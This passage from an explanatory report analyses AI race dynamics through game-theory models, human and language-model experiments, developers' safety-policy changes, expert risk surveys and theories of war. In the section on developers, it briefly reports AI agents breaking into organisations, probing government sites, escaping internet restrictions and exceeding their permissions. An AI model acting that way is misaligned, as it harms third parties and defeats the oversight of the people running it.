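| **8%** | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| **20%** | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader loses only about 1.5 per cent of the value it would have had from racing immediately. Even that loss is enough to keep it racing if it thinks the rival won't slow down too.

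The label "Pacing only" in the bottom row is slightly too optimistic. It means that a strategy of always racing fails, because a firm that is ahead would do better to slow down for a while. But if two firms are exactly level and each is convinced that the other will race regardless, neither gains by slowing alone, since the rival's model would be just as dangerous. Pacing also has to start before safety falls far behind. After that, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing even under the pacing strategy.

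Faster progress in safety also helps, because it reduces the extra growth that racing brings. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent. But when the danger is proportional to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

Firms in this model care only about their own profits, so they may accept a danger that is far too high for everyone else. At a 4 per cent annual risk they prefer to race, although ten years of racing would bring a 33 per cent chance of disaster. Cooperation between firms does not guarantee safety either, because in some cases between the two cutoffs they can take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, which earns both of them more than pacing does. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the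 losses to society.

The firms in the model also agree on how dangerous racing is. If one thought the yearly danger was 3 per cent and the other thought 8, the first would want to race, whatever the true figure was. This may be the model's least realistic assumption, because nobody can measure the danger and a company has a strong incentive to believe a low estimate.

### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

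Three models of a race between two states give different answers on whether the states would show more restraint if the potential catastrophe were worse. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, find that a worse catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find that it can lead both states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

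| | Prize | Loser's fate | Uncertainty | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | AGI, with a larger payoff for the first country | A smaller but positive payoff, less the cost of any catastrophe | Either country may win; both know the payoffs and risks | One country's acceleration brings the whole cost of catastrophe |
| Roussel and colleagues | Superintelligence, if the winner keeps control of it | Anything from nothing to the full prize | A lead makes winning more likely but not certain | Catastrophe can cost more than the prize is worth, and a state that pauses can still win |
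| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | AGI, almost all of it for the winner | Almost nothing, and the same catastrophe as the winner | The value of AGI fluctuates, but this doesn't affect the result | The rival will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously |

In the RAND model, each country chooses baseline or accelerated development, and one of them reaches AGI first. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40. A country that accelerates while its rival stays at baseline raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. Since winning is worth 60 more than losing, the expected gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If either country accelerates, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe rises.

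If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 15, each country expects 70 when both are careful and only 67 if it accelerates alone, so restraint is stable. But a race is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 55 by accelerating too and 43 by being careful. This would be true even if c were 1,000, because the first country to accelerate brings on all of c, so the other gains nothing by holding back.

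Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, each with some chance of producing AGI. Countries earn ordinary returns from AI along the way, and these can matter a great deal when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If c is 10 and each round has a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, countries that commit to one strategy for the whole race will stay careful if accelerating reduces their ordinary returns by slightly more than 0.22 per round. Restraint becomes harder if accelerating increases those returns. By contrast, a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other, and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential and other risks that build up over time.

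### The moratorium model

Roussel and colleagues assume that a superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control if the winning state raced, and no chance if it paused. They base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers. Their formulas give the following cutoffs for two equally capable states, with the harm from a catastrophe expressed as a multiple of the prize.

| | Cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
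|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, small leads count heavily** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, small leads count less** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Loser keeps 30% of the prize, small leads count heavily** | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two cutoffs, states may either race or pause, as in the RAND model. Above the second cutoff they always pause, which can't happen in the RAND model. It can happen here because a state that pauses alone removes some of the danger. In the first row, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe.

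Whether rivals hold back also depends on how evenly matched they are. Suppose that one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and that conditions are otherwise those of the first row. If the harm from a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of the prize, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard then wins 38 per cent of the time, which leaves about a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. By contrast, in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

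Roussel and colleagues interpret the difference between the first two rows as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. This doesn't quite match their formula, in which somebody always wins. The rows differ in how much a small advantage counts, so the result is closer to Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them.

The word "moratorium" is also a little misleading. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins the race, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. The model therefore describes a very careful race. It leaves out the possibility that a pause fails to make the technology safe, and what states would lose by going without it for decades.

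Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government considers the loss 1.6 times as large as the prize. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

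### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares a state's expected payoff from deploying AGI first with its expected payoff from letting a rival do so. Suppose that AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and is worth 50 if it is. Deploying it takes 10 off the deploying state's payoff, and a catastrophe takes 300 off each state's. The state that deploys first expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 − 10 = −30. If it lets its rival go first and gets no share of the benefit, it expects −0.2 × 300 = −60, so it deploys despite the expected loss.

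The expected loss from catastrophe, 60, is part of both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison. Even if a catastrophe caused a loss of 3,000, the state would gain just as much by going first. The paper calls the range of prizes at which a state deploys despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example, a state wants to go first if the prize is worth at least 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if the prize is worth at least 87.5. A worse catastrophe raises only the second threshold, which makes the region larger.

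Like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the state accepts an expected loss only because its rival would otherwise go first. The paper contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where a side that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

The paper explains its disagreement with RAND by saying that RAND's countries choose before the race begins, whereas its own players are already in one. That is a fair distinction, but players already in a race may still be able to influence their rivals. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are also in a race, and each can affect the other's speed by changing its own. In these models, the size of a disaster matters only when a party's restraint can change what its rival does or reduce the danger directly.

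Giving the loser a small share of the prize wouldn't change much. With a prize of 50, a state would prefer to follow only if the loser received more than a third of it. The loser's share would have to be about 46 per cent for the states to delay deployment until it benefits them jointly.

The danger also stops cancelling out if a state believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it gives its own AGI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. The catastrophe now adds 0.1 × 300 = 30 to its gain from going first, so the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to win. If both states believe they are the more careful one, both race harder, even though at least one of them is wrong.

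### Why information can help or harm

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks once they know their capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Both results can hold because they concern information that arrives at different times and serves different purposes.

In the version with hidden progress, a firm sees its rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead, and keeps it even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. In the example with cutoffs of 5 and 15 per cent, the paper's formula puts the longest delay at which pacing can last at about one year if the danger is 6 per cent a year, and about three years if it is 8 per cent. Pacing can't last with any delay if the danger is below 5 per cent, and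 can last with any delay if it is 15 per cent or more. The profit rates are invented, so these figures illustrate how the delay matters but don't estimate how much secrecy real firms could tolerate.

Information about a rival makes it easier to hold back here because a firm can see what its rival has done while there is still time to respond. A firm also has less to gain by speeding up if it expects its rival to notice quickly.

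In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong they are before they make their only choice, and nobody can respond to it afterwards. A weak team learns only that it has little to lose, and two close rivals learn only that a small cut in safety might decide the race. The information can't help anyone detect or punish a team that cuts safety. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions of observation and coordination over time don't arise in a race of this kind. The same limit applies to Emery-Xu and colleagues' results on what states learn about each other's capability.

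It is hard for firms to reveal their conduct without also revealing their strength. Anyone who knows where a firm started and how fast it has moved since then also knows roughly how capable it is.

Monitoring also helps less when one side is close to winning. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* there is no final prize, so a firm that discovers a breach can always respond by racing. In the RAND model, AGI might arrive in the same round that a country cheats, in which case the other country's response would come too late. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that reliable verification would calm a race early on, when each side can see that the other is years from success. Later, a state that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system of its own. The paper argues this informally rather than deriving it from its equations.

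*Racing to Ruin* adds the problem of trust by modeling two firms that can stop developing but can never start again. The danger comes only from further development. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the point where one more step wouldn't be worth the risk even if the rival stood still. A firm can safely stop there because the other will see it and have no reason to go on. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the one that stops loses ground while the other keeps endangering both, so both may race until disaster strikes.

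Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. In their example, each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. When the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

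Faster detection can do harm at the intermediate level because a firm then loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops first. Better monitoring can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, but further improvement can restore it, once each firm can count on the other to see it stop and follow almost immediately.

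## How people and companies behave in AI races

Rivals in these models know their payoffs and choose whatever serves them best. People are less predictable, so some researchers have had volunteers play the AI race as a game for money. The behavior of real developers is more relevant but harder to interpret, because a company that cuts or extends its safety work usually has several reasons.

### The race game

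*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model of a race between two developers. Each needs W steps to finish and chooses safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe round moves a developer one step forward and costs it a little money. An unsafe round costs nothing and moves it s steps forward, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a prize B. A developer that was unsafe in every round loses everything with probability p, and one that was unsafe in half the rounds loses everything with probability p/2. In the basic version, only the developer that took the risk suffers this loss, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model ruins everyone.

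In a short race, the prize matters much more than anything the developers earn on the way. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p)sB/(2W). Both are better off with safety when 1 is greater than s(1 − p), which means

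p > 1 − 1/s.

Developers won't necessarily choose what is better for both. Han and colleagues assume that they copy whichever strategy earns more. Safety then tends to spread if it does better against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, but it also has to survive the setback. Safety therefore spreads when 1/2 is greater than (3/2)s(1 − p), or

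p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, these two cutoffs are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, developers do better by taking the risk because they reach the prize sooner. Between the cutoffs, both would do better by developing safely, but they tend to develop unsafely. Above 78 per cent, the danger to themselves is enough to make them develop safely. "Better" again counts only the developers' own earnings.

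In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize at the end. Han and colleagues find that developers may then be too cautious, especially if customers are likely to discover unsafe work and refuse to buy it. They conclude that a regulator needs to know how long the race will last before deciding what to require.

Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated the game on networks of up to 1,024 developers. The results hardly changed when each developer competed with four neighbours on a grid, but unsafe play became much rarer when a few developers had far more rivals than the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry through the firms with the most competitors. This probably fits the wide market for AI products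 better than the frontier, which has only a handful of developers.

### What people did in the game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the game on human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other participant.

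A safe move took a company 1 step forward and an unsafe move took it 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned more points that round, with 2.4 against a safe move and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

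Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their two main predictions before collecting any data, and the data supported neither. They had expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict how they would play.

The game's payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. The table gives a player's expected earnings in a race of average length (nine rounds) and the share of unsafe moves people made from the second round on.

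| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | One unsafe move against a safe rival | Unsafe moves by real players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 | 56% |

A player who is always unsafe does very badly at the higher levels of risk. But a player who makes a single unsafe move against a safe rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with a risk of only 10 per cent even in the bottom row. Players are therefore almost equally tempted to get slightly ahead in all three versions.

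The higher figure in the top row is difficult to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of its players, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. In the 10 per cent version, two unsafe players can also expect to earn slightly more than two safe ones, so unsafe play there isn't a failure to cooperate.

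The researchers did not preregister the analyses behind the experiment's main findings. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players' behaviour was therefore closer to tit for tat than to a fixed taste for risk. The link is weaker in a second analysis, which accounts for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. In that analysis, the effect of a rival's unsafe move on a player who had just played safe narrowly misses statistical significance.

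The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is more fragile. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this result is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for each player's first move. Among players whose last move was unsafe, by contrast, those in the lead were estimated to be slightly more likely to take another risk.

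The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Testing that would require comparing them with people who played alone or shared the prize. A setback also cost a player only about £2 and hurt nobody else, whereas a frontier developer's mistake could harm millions. But a company's lawyers, directors and regulators can object to a reckless decision. The game is better evidence for the narrower claim that one party's unsafe choice can prompt another's, even when the second party puts its own winnings at risk.

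### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the 340 people. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study isn't an independent check on their experiment.

The models differed widely in how often they made unsafe moves. Over the first five rounds, 17 per cent of moves by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano were unsafe, compared with 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for its Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The figure for people was 56 per cent, but they varied much more among themselves than any one model did from race to race. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into 11 common patterns of play and found people in all 11, while Claude Opus 5's races fell into only two.

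Theory didn't predict human behaviour well either. In the version of Han's model where successful strategies spread quickly, 99 per cent of moves are unsafe at the lowest risk level, 98 per cent at the middle level and 2 per cent at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human data only by assuming that earnings weakly influence which strategies people adopt.

Some of the differences between models may come from misunderstanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed with the story around the game. In one set of tests, it never played unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so in up to a third of its moves in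 other stories with identical rules.

In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading (33 per cent against 20), as the theory of falling behind would suggest. But when its instructions described its company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the order reversed, to 50 per cent when it was last and 63 per cent when it was leading. These results are a reason to be wary of using language models as cheap substitutes for human volunteers. They would be more directly relevant to AI races if companies began letting such models make safety decisions.

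### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which people act as governments and technology companies competing to build AI that would radically transform society. It is less controlled than a laboratory game, but its choices are more realistic because players can negotiate, spy, regulate and break their promises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An outside specialist interviewed the three senior facilitators about their impressions.

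In the games, a race generally developed between the companies. Players who ran companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Several teams often reached the goal at about the same time. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and usually needed a government to impose them, and players often deceived each other even after agreeing. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors.

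These observations are useful because they include behaviour that simpler games rule out, such as saying one thing to a regulator and doing another, but they are weak evidence of how often people would behave this way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the exercise to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it is not surprising that players raced. The findings also depend on what three facilitators noticed and remembered over four years.

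### What developers have done

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its new models, compared with months for earlier ones. The newspaper's sources linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, since a company in a hurry has a good reason to automate its tests. A test's length is a poor measure of its quality, although some dangerous abilities may take a long time to find.

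Days later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its most dangerous models need. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

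Competition is the explicit reason for this clause, but the clause only permits OpenAI to change its safeguards, so it isn't evidence that the company has weakened them. It resembles a strategy in Han's game that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. The threat of a response can encourage restraint, as it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but if one company lapses, copying can also lower the standard for everyone.

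Anthropic's change went further. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026, which is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, dropped this promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It leaves only the narrower promise mentioned earlier, to delay while Anthropic has a significant lead.

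Competition must partly explain the new condition, which depends on a competitor's position. A less selfish argument for the condition is that, by the one-agent test, a pause by Anthropic alone might remove little of the danger, and a relatively careful developer would lose its influence. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites work on both companies' policies when it warns that self-regulation may fail.

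A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

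In late September, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. News agencies gave different reasons. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an agent that had escaped internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked it to incidents over the summer and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

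OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. This is perhaps the clearest exception to the idea that a company always releases a model as soon as it can. However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because an agent that exceeds its permissions is a bad product.

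Competition neither caused nor prevented these pauses. They are hard to reconcile with a prisoner's dilemma in which moving faster is always the better choice. They fit Han's game better, in which a developer chooses safety without any agreement if the likely setback to itself is large enough. By the summer of 2026, the danger was no longer hypothetical for either company, and more incidents could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

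Each company had its own incident to deal with, so neither needed the other's restraint as a reason to pause, though the pauses might look like two rivals slowing down together. Both had already paused when Dario Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow its pace. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they would have paused for longer without competitors.

The earlier decisions concerned dangers that had not yet harmed anyone. Tests and a promise to pause are most valuable before an incident, but at that point they take time and customers can't see what they prevent. The record from 2025 and 2026 suggests that developers give up these precautions more easily than they ignore a failure that has already happened, but it covers only two companies and relies heavily on what they chose to disclose.

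### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 for severity on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the highest score among the 24 risks in the study, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance (interval 12.0 to 21.6 per cent) of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were.

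The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts divided 100 percentage points between the five levels of severity, and gave the highest level an average of 16.6. They could have disagreed a great deal, because the average would be about the same if every expert said 17 per cent, or if a third said 50 and the rest said zero.

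The 16.6 per cent is a summary of what experts believe. It can't be calculated from past cases, as an airline's crash risk can, because there is no collection of past AI races in which to count catastrophes. The study warns that its values are not calibrated frequencies. The interval shows only how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, so it doesn't account for the possibility that all of them are wrong in the same direction.

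The choice of experts may have raised the figure. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and people who study a danger may worry about it more than others do. For competitive dynamics, 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices. According to the study, specialists also often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do.

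"Catastrophic" covers outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An expert thinking of a financial crash and one thinking of a war could therefore give the same answer. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

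The experts' estimate for competitive dynamics fell to about 7 per cent when they assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This was one of the largest reductions in the study. It may mean that experts consider races relatively easy to calm, or it may just mean that the estimate started high and had more room to fall. The survey didn't specify what the efforts would be, so each expert had to imagine their own set of policies. The final round ended in November 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise and before either company paused its training.

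## How competition between states can raise the risk of war

A government that falls behind in AI may fear for its independence and, unlike a company, can respond with military force. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China towards superintelligence carries three dangers: either country could lose, the rivalry could turn into a war, and humanity could lose control of the AI. Loss of control would be new, but defeat and war are familiar from earlier arms races, and scholars have studied for decades how two governments that both want peace can end up fighting.

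### The security dilemma

States have no authority above them to protect them, so they have to protect themselves. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that many of the ways they do this make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also cut off other countries' trade. Before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, thought this fleet posed no threat to Germany comparable to the one a German fleet would pose to Britain, because "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". But the Germans knew that the British fleet could still take their colonies and merchant ships.

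Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

In peacetime, the offence-defence balance affects how rivals respond to each other's spending. Suppose one state spends 100 on forces that could attack its neighbour. If the neighbour can restore its security by spending 50 on defences, and each later response is half the size of the last, the two states' total spending never passes 200. If each response has to be 20 per cent larger than the last, the amounts run 100, 120, 144 and keep growing. In a crisis, the balance affects whether striking first is better than waiting. When attack has the advantage, even a state that wants only to keep what it has may feel it has to strike before its rival does.

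When states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. A fortress, for example, can't be used to invade a neighbour. But if the same equipment serves for both attack and defence, a peaceful state and an aggressive one will buy the same things.

Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they have been badly wrong. Bismarck's quick victories, won with limited losses, convinced European governments that attack had the advantage, which made waiting seem dangerous in 1914. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. By 1939, Britain and France were so sure of the defence's advantage that they never seriously considered attacking Germany while its army was busy in Poland, although Jervis thinks an attack might have succeeded.

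### Why AI is hard to count or classify

A government can count a rival's missile silos in satellite photographs and compare the number with its own, but it can't assess a rival's AI models this way. Rendall and colleagues note that existing tests of AI capability are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are supposed to, so two governments could reach very different conclusions about which of them is ahead.

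Disagreements like this have contributed to wars. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 per cent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), points out that the two estimates of victory add up to more than 100 per cent. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses, but telling Russia how it planned to win would have made victory less likely. AI could create more secrets of this kind. If a state's models find a way into a rival's air defences, the state can't prove this to the rival without helping the rival close the gap.

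AI is also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays published by RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply intertwined and often work in the same way. Inspectors verifying a limit on military AI would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. In his own essay, Miles Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether computing power was serving civilian or military purposes. If China builds a data centre to design medicines, it therefore has no easy way to convince Washington that the machines won't also be used to plan cyberattacks, and an American company has the same problem with Beijing.

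It is much less clear whether AI favours attack. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that it will, for instance by helping states or terrorists invent biological weapons. In an essay for RAND, Fearon guesses that it will favour defence on land, because attackers have to cross open ground, and better surveillance and targeting make this more dangerous, as drones already have. He adds that if both sides could hack each other's military systems, each might be more reluctant to attack because it couldn't be sure its own equipment would work. But if only one side could do this, it could gain a large advantage, at least for a while. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

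AI therefore does badly on one of Jervis's variables, and the other is still unsettled. That uncertainty might be more dangerous than the technology. According to the collection editors' summary of her essay, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from a long and ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being open with each other, but states that think they are racing have good reasons to be secretive.

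### Fighting now to avoid a worse peace

War can break out even when two states understand each other perfectly. Fearon argues that because war destroys lives and resources, there is always some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a state whose power is growing may be unable to promise that it will respect the division later, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

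Suppose two states divide a stake worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's. The stake over all years is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they fight, the winner gets the entire stake from then on, and each side takes a one-time loss of 0.5. One state has a 60 per cent chance of winning this year but is in decline. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5.

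Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 30 per cent next year and stay there. The rising state could then expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5 from a war, so it won't accept less than that in peace. This leaves the declining state at most 3.5, which is worth 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 today. Even if it also gets the whole of this year's stake, peace is worth no more than 4.15, which is less than it expects from war now, so it fights. If its chance of winning will fall only to 50 per cent, peace is worth up to 5.95 by the same calculation, and a deal is possible.

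These calculations assume, generously, that the declining state keeps everything the two sides later save by not fighting. In Fearon's own version, the rising state sets the terms and offers just enough to prevent a war, so peace is worth less to the declining state.

| Chance of winning from next year on | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can be worth if the declining state keeps the later savings | Most that peace can be worth if the rising state sets the terms |
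|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 5.5 | 4.15 | 3.25 |
| **50%** | 5.5 | 5.95 | 5.05 |
| **55%** | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

If the rising state sets the terms, a fall from 60 to 50 per cent is already enough to cause a war. The declining state will accept a fall to 55 per cent, but no further.

Both states lose by fighting. War now gives the declining state 5.5 and the rising state 3.5, while a promise to pay the declining state 0.56 every year would, if kept, give them 5.6 and 4.4. But once the balance of power has shifted, the rising state could get 6.5 from a war, so it would have a strong incentive to demand better terms. The declining state foresees this and, as Fearon emphasises, attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it never expects an invasion.

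The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60 to 30 per cent in six yearly steps of 5 points, a peaceful deal is possible at every step, even when the rising state sets the terms. In the example with a sudden fall to 30 per cent, the declining state would also not attack if war cost it more than 5, half the value of the whole future stake.

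Fearon applies the theory to 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to take risks, but that it took other problems to turn that willingness into a war.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes over prizes that states can't share are also commitment problems, not a separate cause of war. A decisive lead in AI may look like such a prize.

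### Could AI shift power that quickly?

Most people who expect a sudden shift think AI will speed up AI research. Better models would help build even better ones, in a loop researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade unless developers collectively agree to slow down. At that speed, a lead of a few months could become very large.

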